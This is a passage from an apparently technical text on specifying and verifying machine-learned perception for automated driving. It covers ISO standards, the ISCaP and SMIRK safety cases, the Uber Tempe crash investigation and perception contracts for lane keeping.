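| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Each column leads to one type of requirement. Correctness-preservation demands that the model be at least as accurate on changed images within the limit as on the originals:

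accuracy(changed images with Δ ≤ t_c) ≥ accuracy(originals),

where t_c is the limit for accuracy. Prediction-preservation demands that the model keep its answer at least as often across the whole range up to the limit for consistency as it does for the very smallest changes. The second requirement needs no labels, so developers can test it on unlabelled pictures, but like local robustness it can be met by a model that is consistently wrong.

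### None of 13 models passed

Hu and colleagues tested 13 existing image classifiers, some trained on ImageNet and others on CIFAR-10. They had run a second experiment, with four transformations, for CIFAR-10. No model met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence. Some failures on CIFAR-10 were large. One model's accuracy fell from 99.4 to 91.3 per cent under changes in contrast that people tolerated.

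The ImageNet failures are less convincing. ResNet50, a widely used network, was right on 99.53 per cent of original images and 99.08 per cent of noisy ones. The test adds a margin for sampling error, here 1.645 × 0.61 ≈ 1.0 percentage points, so ResNet50 would have needed more than 100 per cent accuracy on the noisy images to pass. Larger samples would have reduced the margin and shown more clearly which models fall short. Hu and colleagues regard several ImageNet models as close to meeting the prediction-preservation requirement.

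### How far the human reference reaches

The measured limits cover frost, blur and darkness, which cameras encounter in practice, at strengths far beyond any certified ball. They also give developers a reason for a number that would otherwise be arbitrary. However, the guarantee is again an average. A model can satisfy the formula while failing on a picture that everyone recognised, provided it does well enough on the others, even though "If a human can see it, so should your system" sounds like a promise about each picture.

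The method also depends on people being good at the task. It sets no requirement beyond the point at which people begin to fail, though one might want a camera to do better than a driver in heavy fog or at night. If people were already guessing on the original pictures, as most would be with tumours in tissue samples, their accuracy could not fall any further, and the procedure would set the limit at the maximum. Experts could replace the paid volunteers, but they would be harder to recruit by the thousand.

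The limits apply only to the changes that somebody listed. The hazard checklist has 954 relevant entries, and the experiment covered eight of them, with one transformation each. It tested no combinations, such as frost on a dark picture, and no transformation in which another object hides part of the car. More experiments would fill some gaps, and they would be fairly quick, since the 5,000 viewings of changed pictures for one transformation take 1,000 seconds in total. But no list will be complete. Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020) argue in *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* that nobody can fully describe the conditions an automated vehicle will face. Even on a motorway, where the typical conditions are well known, designers may overlook a cyclist who is riding there illegally.

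People's answers also differ from one another and between versions of the same picture. In the contrast experiment, their answers became less consistent from a Δ of 0.28, although their accuracy held up to a Δ of 0.77. Accuracy can hold while consistency falls if some people miss a car that others recognised in the original, but the change corrects mistakes on other pictures. Which limit describes what people tolerate depends on whether average accuracy or individual answers matter. The limits also vary with the pictures. For frost, the accuracy limit was 0.84 on ImageNet and 0.61 on the blurrier CIFAR-10, so developers need new measurements for each kind of camera and task.

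Even a well-measured limit is useful only during development, because calculating Δ requires both the original picture and the changed one. In use, a camera behind a frosted windscreen captures only the frosted picture.

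## Pedestrian detection for automatic braking

Carmakers have to show that a car which brakes for pedestrians is safe, and they usually start from a specification. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) asked what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. They examined ISO 26262, the main international standard for the safety of electronics and software in cars. Developers who follow it list the hazards, set a safety goal for each, and break the goals down into requirements for individual components. At every stage they check the design against the requirements from the stage before. This only works if the requirements are complete, and nobody can write complete requirements for recognising a pedestrian.

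Salay and Czarnecki estimated how many of the standard's 83 software methods would remain usable for a learned component, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification, about half of the verification methods (which include inspecting the code by hand) and half of the testing methods become unusable, even if engineers can understand how the component works. If there is a specification but nobody can interpret the component, 97 per cent of the testing methods remain usable, but only 26 per cent of the verification methods do. A neural network that recognises pedestrians lacks a specification and cannot be interpreted.

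A set of labelled training images cannot replace the specification, because it covers only its own examples. These may not represent what the car will encounter, and dangerous situations are often rare among them. Successful training does not count as verification either, because it fits the model to those same examples.

### Partial specifications

Salay and Czarnecki recommended that developers first ask whether they need machine learning. They considered "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" impossible to specify completely, but thought that "detect obstacles within 10 metres" could be specified and then programmed using radar and similar sensors. Every pedestrian is an obstacle, so a car that avoids all obstacles also avoids pedestrians. This follows Meyer's rule for subcontractors, because a stronger guarantee replaces a weaker one. Detecting obstacles is not enough if the car must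 hit one of two obstacles and has to know which is a person. A car that brakes hard for every obstacle may also brake unnecessarily, for example for a plastic bag.

Where a learned component is unavoidable, they proposed writing the strongest partial specification available, together with requirements for the training and test data. A partial specification is a condition that every correct answer must satisfy but that does not determine every answer. One of their examples is that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet (2.44 metres) tall. A program can use this to reject taller objects, but not to accept shorter ones. Another example is that an upright object with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs, properly connected, is a pedestrian. A program can use this to accept objects, but not to reject the rest, because a pedestrian may be in a wheelchair or have their head hidden behind a sign.

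Salay and Czarnecki acknowledged that both conditions are highly likely to hold, but not certain. A tall parent with a child on their shoulders can exceed 8 feet. The second condition also defines a pedestrian in terms of arms and legs, which nobody can define in terms of pixels either. Salay and Czarnecki called this the grounding problem. They suggested describing the body as a jointed model that a program can fit to an image, but developers still have to train part of such a model on examples.

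The same difficulty affects the definition in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019), under which anyone on the road is a pedestrian unless they are inside a vehicle or riding something. This helps people label images, since it settles that someone pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian, but it does not specify how a program should find a person.

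Even an incomplete condition can be useful while the car is driving. Salay and Czarnecki described an arrangement in which the car relies on the learned detector when the detector's confidence is high. When that confidence is low, a simple rule treats any object under 8 feet tall as a pedestrian. The rule causes many false alarms, but it errs on the safe side and programmers can verify it.

### ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800

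ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken sensor. A detector that works as designed but still overlooks a pedestrian falls under ISO 21448, the standard on "safety of the intended functionality", which appeared in its final form in 2022. It requires a systematic search for situations in which the system would be dangerous, rather than a complete specification.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) summarises the process from a late draft. Developers analyse each risk and either accept it as reasonable or look for the conditions that trigger it. If the system's response to those conditions is unacceptable, they change the function. They then test the system in the dangerous situations they know about and search for others, adding any they find to the known ones. Finally, they estimate how likely the car is to encounter a dangerous situation they have not found,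 and decide whether the remaining risk is small enough.

The developers also have to state where and when the system is supposed to work, which engineers call its operational design domain. According to the definition that Marko and colleagues quote from the engineering society SAE, this can include limits on the environment, location, time of day, and kinds of road and traffic. In contract terms, it is the precondition of the whole driving system. "Daylight, dry road, at most 50 km/h" is much easier to check than "images that resemble the test set", but no such list is complete, as the example of the cyclist on the motorway showed.

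Another document, ISO/PAS 8800, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Before either document was final, Borg and colleagues expected that developers would need a solid safety argument, called a safety case, to show compliance with both. A safety case sets out step by step why a system is acceptably safe and what evidence supports each step. Standards like ISO 21448 leave the company to choose the evidence and judge whether it is sufficient.

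### From stopping distance to missed images

A requirement for the detector can start from the car's brakes, without any definition of a pedestrian. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. It takes 0.3 seconds to react and then slows by 8 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is

13.9 × 0.3 + 13.9² / (2 × 8) ≈ 4.2 + 12.1 ≈ 16 metres.

If a person standing in the road first becomes visible at 40 metres, the car has about 24 metres in which to detect them. It covers that distance in 1.7 seconds, during which a camera taking 10 images per second supplies 17 images. The car will therefore stop in time if the detector finds the person in at least one of those images. If the program waits for three detections in a row before it brakes, to avoid false alarms, the detector must find the person in three consecutive images out of the 17.

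The number of images depends heavily on the speed and the road surface:

| Speed | Braking | Stopping distance | Images before it is too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 8 m/s² | 16 m | 17 |
| 50 km/h | 4 m/s² (slippery road) | 28 m | 8 |
| 70 km/h | 8 m/s² | 29 m | 5 |
| 70 km/h | 4 m/s² (slippery road) | 53 m | None |

In the last row, even a perfect detector could not prevent the collision. A requirement that ignores speed and road surface would be too strict for some cars and too weak for others.

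The usual score for a detector, its miss rate per image, is a poor guide to the chance of 17 misses in a row. Suppose the rate is 7 per cent. If misses were independent, the chance of missing the same person 17 times would be 0.07¹⁷, or about 2 in 100 billion billion. But if the detector always recognised 93 per cent of people and never recognised the other 7 per cent, the chance would be 7 per cent. A test on separate photographs would give the same score in both cases.

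In practice, misses are correlated, because an image taken a tenth of a second later shows the same person in the same coat against much the same background. Whatever confused the detector the first time is probably still there. Developers therefore have to test the detector on sequences of images and count how often it misses the same person for too long.

### ISCaP

In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) set out to connect misses in individual images with the risk of a crash, a step they complained existing safety cases skipped. One published template, for example, included sample claims that a vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles and that a detector finds 87 per cent of traffic lights, but it did not show how the detection rate affects the crash rate.

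Their template is called ISCaP, for Integration Safety Case for Perception. For each hazard, developers describe a driving situation and the sequences of perception errors that could cause a crash in it. They then bound the risk by multiplying three probabilities:

P(situation) × P(dangerous errors, given the situation) × P(crash, given both).

The first comes from analysis of the whole vehicle and the third from physics or simulation. Only the second depends on the detector, so developers need to recalculate only that part after retraining the detector. The argument is a form of assume-guarantee reasoning, because it holds only if all the other components work as designed.

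The case study concerns a stopped car instead of a pedestrian. A vehicle approaches the car at up to 40 km/h, using lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. A neural network called PointPillars finds objects in the lidar data and produces 10 results, or frames, per second. A tracking program drops an object only after the network misses it in nine frames in a row. Using simulation and some physics, Salay and colleagues found that in the worst case, interrupting braking for 0.48 seconds, or five frames, leads to a crash. For a crash to happen, the network therefore has to miss the stopped car in at least 9 + 5 = 14 frames, out of a maximum of 55 during the approach.

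The miss rate was measured on KITTI, a collection of driving data recorded in and around Karlsruhe, Germany. Crowded scenes, with more than 10 objects within 40 metres, were treated separately. The upper end of a 99 per cent confidence interval was used to allow for chance in the choice of frames.

| Scenes | Frames tested | Missed | Upper limit | Chance of 14 or more misses in 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
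| Uncrowded | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 0.00115% |
| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 0.206% |

The chance of a dangerous run of misses is about 1 in 10,000 approaches, weighted by how common each kind of scene is. Salay and colleagues assumed that such a run always causes a crash and that the vehicle meets a stopped car at every intersection, with intersections 500 metres apart. Their final bound is 2.2 × 10⁻⁷.

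This bound is a probability per frame, and the vehicle processes 36,000 frames an hour, so even such a small value allows one crash every 5,000 km, or about 320 per million miles, from this hazard alone. That is more than three times the 89 crashes per million miles in the template they criticised. The true rate may be far lower, since several of the assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, but a bound this loose could not show that a car is safe.

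The network missed a smaller share of cars in crowded scenes, but these scenes account for nearly nine tenths of the bound because only 67 crowded frames were available. The network missed three of them. The formula for the confidence interval is also unreliable with so few misses. An exact calculation gives an upper limit of about 15 per cent instead of 11, which would make the final bound roughly 16 times as high. Adding crowded frames would probably improve the result more than improving the network would.

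The calculation assumes that misses are independent, and collecting frames would not make that true. Salay and colleagues consider the assumption appropriate for typical cars but not for unusual ones, which the network may miss in every frame. If one stopped car in 1,000 were of a kind the network never recognised, the chance of a dangerous run would be at least 1 in 1,000, ten times the calculated figure. They suggest a separate formula for unusual cars, but developers would first have to know which cars are unusual and how common they are.

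The bound also leaves out every other hazard. Salay and colleagues cite a US catalogue of situations that accounts for 99.4 per cent of reported crashes involving light vehicles. The remaining 0.6 per cent could serve as a starting point for estimating how much a list of hazards might miss, but the catalogue describes crashes by human drivers, who make different mistakes from automated systems.

### SMIRK

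Borg and his co-authors, from Swedish research institutes and companies, built a complete safety case for the machine-learned component of an automatic braking system for pedestrians and published it along with the software. The system, SMIRK, runs only in a simulator, and they warn against using it in a real vehicle. They followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York that divides the safety case for a learned component into six stages and 34 documents.

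SMIRK's operational design domain is deliberately small. It covers single-lane country roads in clear daylight, with the sun overhead, clean sensors and a maximum speed of 70 km/h. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, so a parent walking with a child is outside the domain. The pedestrian stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h, and must be upright, so the system need not recognise someone lying in the road.

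Radar first checks for objects the car would reach within four seconds. When it finds one, a neural network called YOLOv5 searches the camera image for a pedestrian. If YOLOv5 detects one, a second network checks whether the image resembles the training data, and programmed rules test for impossibilities such as a flying pedestrian. The car brakes only if the result passes all these checks.

Borg and colleagues considered two hazards: missing a pedestrian, and "ghost braking", which is an emergency stop for something that is not a pedestrian. They rated a missed pedestrian as more severe, but thought the driver could usually control the situation by braking. Ghost braking can also kill, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it.

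The second network is a runtime monitor for the unwritten precondition that an image should resemble the training data. It protects against ghost braking but can increase the risk that the car fails to brake for a pedestrian. For example, the car may not brake if YOLOv5 correctly detects a pedestrian in an unusual costume but the monitor flags the image as unlike the training data. A program can stop with an error message when an input violates the precondition of a square-root routine, but a car four seconds from an unfamiliar object must either brake or keep driving, and either could be wrong.

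The numerical requirements apply to objects that the radar has already flagged:

| Quantity | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Accuracy within 80 m | 93% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% |
| False detections within 80 m | At most 1 per 1,000 images |
| Sequences of five images, within 80 m | At most one miss in 99% of sequences |
| Estimated position | Within 50 cm of the true position |
| Speed | At least 10 images per second |

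The requirement on sequences comes closest to what automatic braking needs. It allows two or more misses in at most 1 per cent of five-image sequences. If misses are independent, this is stricter than the 7 per cent limit, because a miss rate of 7 per cent would produce two or more misses in about 4.2 per cent of sequences. The miss rate would have to fall to about 3.3 per cent. However, a detector that never recognises one pedestrian in 100 and always recognises the others would meet this requirement, as well as the limits on accuracy and missed pedestrians, if all the pedestrians appear in equally many images. The car would run into that one pedestrian in 100 unless the driver intervened. A more general requirement, that the system must identify pedestrians in "all valid scenarios", rules this detector out but gives no way of testing for it.

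Some of the numbers are also only loosely based on how the car must perform. The four-second threshold came from an earlier system, and Borg and colleagues checked it against braking distances at different speeds. They took the 93 per cent accuracy from an example in the AMLAS guidance and then checked in tests that it suited SMIRK. They did not derive it from an acceptable number of collisions, the step that ISCaP was meant to supply.

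The images come from the simulator. Eight human figures, including a child and a construction worker, each appear in 616 scenarios that vary the speed, direction and distance, giving 4,928 scenarios in all. The detector was trained on three of these figures, and three others (a businesswoman, the child and the construction worker) were kept for the final tests. The tests therefore show whether the detector can recognise people it has never seen. But however many images they contain, they cover only three appearances, so they could easily miss a weakness in detecting people in other kinds of clothing.

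The objects that SMIRK should not brake for are even less varied. The simulator supplied a sphere, a cube, a cone, a pyramid and a cylinder. A detector that ignores all five may still mistake a dog or a tree stump for a person. Borg and colleagues report as one of their main lessons that simulated data particularly limit the value of the negative examples.

They nevertheless claim sufficient evidence for the learned component within its domain. Their safety case is valuable because other researchers can examine every requirement, image and argument, which carmakers rarely allow. It also shows how much work it takes to make such a case for even one pedestrian on an empty road. Anyone extending it to night driving or city traffic would need new requirements and data, and would have to repeat most of the tests.

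### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The car, a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system, was travelling at 63 km/h on impact. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the system had recorded. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

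| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
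| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system detected the woman early enough to stop the car. At about 71 km/h, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and the system's limits on how hard and how abruptly it could brake, the car needed about 47 metres to stop. At that speed, the car would travel 47 metres in 2.4 seconds, so the system had to initiate braking at least 2.4 seconds before the car would reach her. The system first detected her more than three seconds before that deadline.

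The system never classified her as a pedestrian, and its classification kept changing. The software that predicted where objects would go made this error matter more, because it ignored an object's earlier positions whenever the classification changed. Without those positions it could not tell that she was moving, so it treated her as stationary. Once a classification had lasted for a moment, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow that lane. It therefore predicted that she would travel alongside the car when she was walking into its path.

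The design also lacked a requirement to consider pedestrians who cross away from a crossing, the NTSB found. The program assigned such pedestrians no explicit goal, but it might still have used their speed to predict that they would cross the road if it had continuously classified them as pedestrians. A better classifier might therefore have prevented the crash. A program that kept the earlier positions of every object, regardless of its class, might also have prevented it. Programmers could have written the requirement to keep those positions in full, because it needs no definition of a pedestrian.

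The situation was also within the operational design domain. Uber restricted its tests in Tempe by speed, type of road and weather, but allowed them at night. The software prevented operators from starting it away from a mapped route, while the operators had to check the weather. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The precondition held, but the system's requirements did not cover people crossing in the middle of the road.

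The system detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact but was designed not to brake for the first second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, the same hazard that SMIRK's developers called ghost braking. After the delay, the system could not avoid a collision within its braking limits, and it was not designed to brake fully just to reduce the force of a crash. It sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually.

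Uber relied on the operator to intervene in such emergencies, but she had been looking down for most of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her distraction by her phone as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's poor risk assessment and operator supervision as contributing causes. The case is a warning about SMIRK's assumption that drivers can usually compensate when it misses a pedestrian. But SMIRK only assists a person who is driving, and it is easier to stay attentive while driving than while only watching, as Uber's operator was.

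Uber's system switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not give one system's commands priority over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its own system would have avoided the collision in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it does not show how reliably the system would have recognised her at night.

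After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes and to brake as hard as its limits allow even if it cannot avoid a collision. Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have identified the woman correctly and started braking more than four seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019). Uber made these changes knowing what had gone wrong, so success in that situation is weak evidence that the software would handle one nobody has anticipated.

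## Lane keeping with a contract on perception errors

A lane-keeping program needs to know where the car is in its lane, and often a neural network estimates this from a camera image. Nobody can write down which images show a car 30 centimetres to the right of the centre. The requirement for the whole car is much simpler, because it only has to stay in its lane. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) starts from that requirement. Its perception contract specifies which errors in the estimate still allow the steering program to keep the car in its lane, without describing the images. Engineers can similarly derive a braking requirement for a pedestrian detector from the stopping distance, but a perception contract applies to each individual estimate and comes with a proof.

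### Errors that the steering can tolerate

In a much simplified example, a car must stay within 1 metre of the centre of its lane. Let d be its true offset in metres, positive to the right, and d̂ the offset that a network estimates from the camera image. At each step, the steering program moves the car back by half the estimated offset, so the next offset is d − 0.5·d̂. With perfect estimates, the offset halves at every step, so |d| ≤ 1 is an invariant.

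Hoare's rule for assignment determines which wrong estimates preserve it. If |d| ≤ 1 is to hold after d := d − 0.5·d̂, then |d − 0.5·d̂| ≤ 1 must hold before it. With e = d̂ − d for the error, this becomes

|d − e| ≤ 2.

| True offset d | Harmless estimates d̂ | Harmless errors e |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 to 2 | −2 to 2 |
| 0.5 | −1 to 3 | −1.5 to 2.5 |
| 1 | 0 to 4 | −1 to 3 |

At the centre, the estimate may be wrong by 2 metres in either direction. At the right-hand limit, it may be 3 metres too high, which only makes the car steer back more sharply. But it may be no more than 1 metre too low, because a larger error would make the estimate negative and the car would steer further to the right. A single limit on the size of the error for every position could therefore be no larger than 1 metre.

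In general, a perception contract is a condition on pairs (g, ĝ) of a true and an estimated state. If g satisfies the invariant and the pair satisfies the contract, then acting on ĝ must preserve the invariant. In the example, |d − e| ≤ 2 is the most permissive contract, and any stricter condition, such as |e| ≤ 1, is also valid.

The pair must be harmless for all values of the quantities the contract leaves out, such as the car's speed. Suppose the same steering command moves a slow car by 0.5·d̂ and a fast car by 0.8·d̂. If both cars start at the centre and the estimate is 1.5 metres, the slow car moves 0.75 metres to the left, but the fast one moves 1.2 metres and violates the invariant. A contract that covers both speeds can allow an error of at most 1.25 metres at the centre.

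### What can be proved and what can only be tested

The safety argument has two parts. The first is that the car stays in its lane as long as every estimate meets the contract. A verification program can prove this, because the proof involves only the steering program, the equations of motion and the invariant. The second is that the network's estimates meet the contract. Developers can test this but not prove it, because no mathematical model specifies which images a camera will take at each position.

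In Meyer's terms, the network is the supplier, the steering program is its client, and the perception contract is the network's postcondition. The contract refers to the true position, which neither component has access to during driving. Astorga and colleagues compare the true position to a ghost variable, which programmers introduce for a proof and the running program never uses.

The proof of the first part is an induction like the one for a loop invariant. The car starts in a state that satisfies the invariant. If the estimate meets the contract, the steering command preserves the invariant. A model of the environment describes every way the car might then move. If the actual movement is one of these, the invariant still holds at the start of the next step.

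Like other assume-guarantee proofs, this one requires its assumptions to hold without exception. Suppose a network met its contract on 99.9 per cent of images, with independent failures. A drive with 400 images would still have about a one in three chance of containing a violation.

### Balls around the typical estimate

In an earlier paper from the same university, *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021), Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues looked for tolerable errors with a simpler method. They divided a car's possible positions and headings into regions. For each region, they fitted a linear formula that predicts the network's typical estimate, including any systematic error, from the true values. An optimisation program then searched for the harmful estimate closest to the typical one. All estimates closer than that are harmless and form a ball around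 the typical estimate.

In the simplified example, suppose the network typically reports 0.9·d when the true offset d is between 0.8 and 1 metre. At d = 1 the typical estimate is 0.9, and harmful estimates begin just below 0, so the ball can have a radius of almost 0.9. A larger ball would fit at d = 0.8, but the same radius must apply to the whole region.

Hsieh's team wrote the result as an ordinary software contract in C. The precondition requires the car's state to be in one of the regions, and the postcondition requires the estimate to be in that region's ball. They then replaced the network with a function that may return any value the postcondition allows, and used CBMC, a verifier for C programs, to prove that the steering code preserves the invariant when it uses this function.

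Hsieh and colleagues measured how well the balls describe the real network by the share of test estimates that fell inside them. With the smallest regions, this share exceeded 90 per cent in several places but was very low near the centre of the lane. Their invariant required that a measure of the car's deviation from its ideal course never increase. A car that is exactly on course can meet this requirement only with a perfect estimate, so the tolerated error shrinks to zero where the car is safest. They therefore considered the low share there unimportant.

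They also warned against reading the share as a probability that the car is safe, because they had sampled positions and headings uniformly, while a real car spends much more time in some positions than in others. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) criticises the approach for relying on such measurements without any formal bound on how often the estimates satisfy the contract.

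### Learning a contract from counterexamples

A ball fits poorly when harmful estimates lie mostly on one side, as they do at the edge of the lane. Astorga's team instead used decision trees, which accept or reject a pair through a series of yes-or-no questions. Their program, Perceptor, builds each tree in a loop. A learner proposes a contract that accepts every harmless pair in the training data. A verifier then searches for a pair that the contract accepts but that breaks the invariant. If it finds one, the learner adds it to the training data and proposes a new contract. The loop ends when the verifier finds no such counterexample.

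In the simplified example, suppose the training data contain three images with errors of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 metres. The learner uses only the error and sets each limit halfway between the harmless and harmful errors in the data.

| Round | Proposed contract | Counterexample | Next offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accept everything | d = 1, d̂ = −1 (e = −2) | 1.5 |
| 2 | e ≥ −0.9 | d = −1, d̂ = 1 (e = 2) | −1.5 |
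| 3 | −0.9 ≤ e ≤ 1.15 | d = −1, d̂ = 0.15 (e = 1.15) | −1.075 |
| 4 | −0.9 ≤ e ≤ 0.725 | None | – |

The final contract is valid, since |d − e| can be at most 1.9. It is also stricter than necessary, because it rejects an error of 1.5 metres even when the car is at the centre and could tolerate it.

Perceptor's queries can use either the errors alone or the true and estimated values separately. With separate values, the tolerated error can depend on the car's position. The queries always involve simple sums and differences, so the optimisation program Gurobi can serve as the verifier. Gurobi sometimes returned counterexamples that were only rounding errors. The team accepted the contract if Gurobi found no genuine counterexamples, though they concede that this is not a proof.

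### LaneNet on an electric car

The main experiment used a simulation of the Polaris GEM e2, a small electric car, on lanes 4 metres wide. LaneNet, a neural network that finds lane markings, supplied the car's offset d and its heading error ψ, the angle between the lane and the car's heading. A standard steering program, the Stanley controller, then set the steering angle to

ψ + arctan(0.45·d / v),

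limited to 35 degrees either way, where v is the speed. A car that is parallel to the lane but 1 metre off centre at 2.8 metres per second steers back at about 9 degrees.

Each run started within 1.2 metres of the lane centre, with a heading error of at most 15 degrees. The invariant restricts the tracking error V = √(d² + ψ²), where d is the distance from the lane centre in metres and ψ is the heading error in radians. V must never increase in the strict version, but may increase in the relaxed version as long as it stays below 1. Either version keeps the centre of the front axle within about 1.23 metres of the lane centre, which leaves 0.77 metres between the axle's centre and the lane edge for that half of the car.

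For training, the team generated 24,144 simulated images with known positions, on roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn. They divided the positions and headings into 40 regions and looked for a separate contract for each. Under the relaxed invariant, all the training estimates were harmless in 30 regions, but the other ten included some harmful ones. When the car is near the edge of its lane and pointing away from the centre, LaneNet often fails and the steering program drives the car off the road. Astorga and colleagues say that the complete system is not safe. A contract for a region with harmful estimates can accept the harmless ones, but the network will sometimes violate it.

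The second experiment used a simulated farm robot that drives between rows of crops 76 centimetres apart. Its perception system, CropFollow, uses a different network from the car's, and the robot also moves and steers differently. The robot must not touch the plants. It also must not turn more than 30 degrees from the row, because its camera would then face the crops and the network would fail. The training data were 7,733 images of five simulated fields.

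The team then tested the contracts on new simulated runs, 800 of 20 seconds each for the car and 400 of 10 seconds each for the robot. The table gives the results for contracts that use true and estimated values separately, with the car at constant speed.

| System and invariant | Training estimates in the region | Contracts found | New pairs classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, strict | All harmless | 19 of 22 | 91.6% |
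| Car, strict | Some harmful | 12 of 18 | 53.6% |
| Car, relaxed | All harmless | 26 of 30 | 99.9% |
| Car, relaxed | Some harmful | 7 of 10 | 88.6% |
| Robot, relaxed | All harmless | 14 of 14 | 100% |
| Robot, relaxed | Some harmful | 11 of 11 | 99.5% |

When the team let the car's speed vary between 2.5 and 3 metres per second, Perceptor found contracts for all 40 regions with the relaxed invariant. According to the paper's text, it also found them for all 30 harmless regions at constant speed, but the results table has only 26. The search took an average of one to 17 minutes per region, depending on the settings, and up to 141 rounds. The older method with balls needed about five seconds, but in regions with harmful estimates its balls covered an average of only 51 per cent of the harmless training estimates, while the decision trees covered all of them.

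### What the percentages measure

A pair counts as correctly classified if the contract accepts it and it is harmless, or if the contract rejects it and it is harmful. The verifier has already excluded contracts that accept harmful pairs, so nearly all the misclassified pairs must be harmless ones that the contract rejects. The 88.6 per cent is the share of pairs classified correctly, not the share of images on which LaneNet met its contract. A harmful estimate that the contract rejects raises this score, even though it could send the car off the road. The safety argument depends on the share of estimates that meet the contract, which Astorga's team does not report for the new runs.

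The 99.9 per cent score for the 30 harmless regions is also less impressive than it looks, because the network could not have failed in 20 of them. Those 20, half of the 40 regions overall, lie within 60 centimetres of the centre, where V is at most about 0.65. The car covers only 14 centimetres in one step and can turn by less than 3 degrees, so V cannot rise above 1 in that step, whatever the network estimates. A contract there can accept every estimate, and no test can find a violation. The proof still holds, because a car that keeps receiving bad estimates will drift into a region where the contract is stricter.

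One of the contracts shows how strict they can be further out. It applies when the car is 0.6 to 1.2 metres to the left of the centre and heading back towards it at roughly 6 to 9 degrees. Let y be the true distance to the left and θ the true heading, negative towards the centre. The network's estimates d̂ and ψ̂ should then be −y and −θ. The contract reads:

- if y + θ + d̂ + ψ̂ ≥ 0.163, then y + θ − ψ̂ ≥ 0.859 and y + θ + d̂ + ψ̂ < 0.415;
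- otherwise, θ + ψ̂ < 0.132.

For a perfect estimate, the first sum and θ + ψ̂ are both 0, so the contract accepts it. If the heading estimate is exact, the contract also accepts any estimate that places the car too far from the centre. It always accepts an estimate that places the car less than 16 centimetres too close to the centre, and near the outer edge of the region it accepts one that is up to 41 centimetres too close.

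Suppose the car is 1 metre left of the centre, heading 0.13 radians towards it, and the network places it at 0.8 metres. The first sum is 0.2 and y + θ − ψ̂ is only 0.74, so the contract rejects the estimate. Yet at 2.8 metres per second the car would steer almost straight ahead and be 1.8 centimetres closer to the centre after the next step. The contract rejects this harmless estimate because the tree has to derive its limits from a finite set of examples. Astorga's team doubts that people could write such contracts by hand, but people can read them and use calculations like this one to find where a contract is needlessly strict.

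### The model of the road and the choice of invariant

The proof assumes that the model of the environment includes everything the real car might do. The model in the lane-keeping experiment treats the car as a bicycle that moves exactly as it is steered. A car that skids on ice breaks the proof's assumption even if its perception is perfect.

If developers make the model more cautious, the contract becomes stricter. In the simplified example, suppose wind or a slippery surface can shift the car by up to 0.2 metres at each step. The steering then has to bring it within 0.8 metres, which requires |d − e| ≤ 1.6. At the right-hand limit, the estimate may now be at most 0.6 metres too low, instead of 1 metre. If the shift can reach 0.5 metres, the estimate there must not be too low at all, and with larger shifts even perfect estimates are not enough.

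Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) make the general point in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* that a guarantee about a model applies to a real machine only if the assumptions connecting the two are true. They extracted 423 assumptions from 104 papers on the control and verification of such machines, and found that authors often underspecified assumptions about sensing and perception and rarely stated those about neural networks. A perception contract improves on this by writing the assumption about the network as a formula that others can test. The assumption that the real road matches the model is still as hard to check.

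Someone must also supply the invariant. One that is too strict, such as requiring that the tracking error never increase, produces a contract that no realistic network can meet near the centre of the lane. A looser one may produce a contract that accepts any estimate in much of the lane. Both invariants in the lane-keeping experiment keep the car in its lane, despite these different requirements for the network.

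The contracts also cover one image at a time, although many driving programs combine estimates from several. Astorga's team leaves sequences of images for later work. The approach is most natural for quantities that every image has, such as the offset from the centre of a lane. If a detector misses a pedestrian, it returns no position for a contract to compare with the true one, so developers would first have to define what counts as an estimate of an empty road.

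### Error bounds for whole drives

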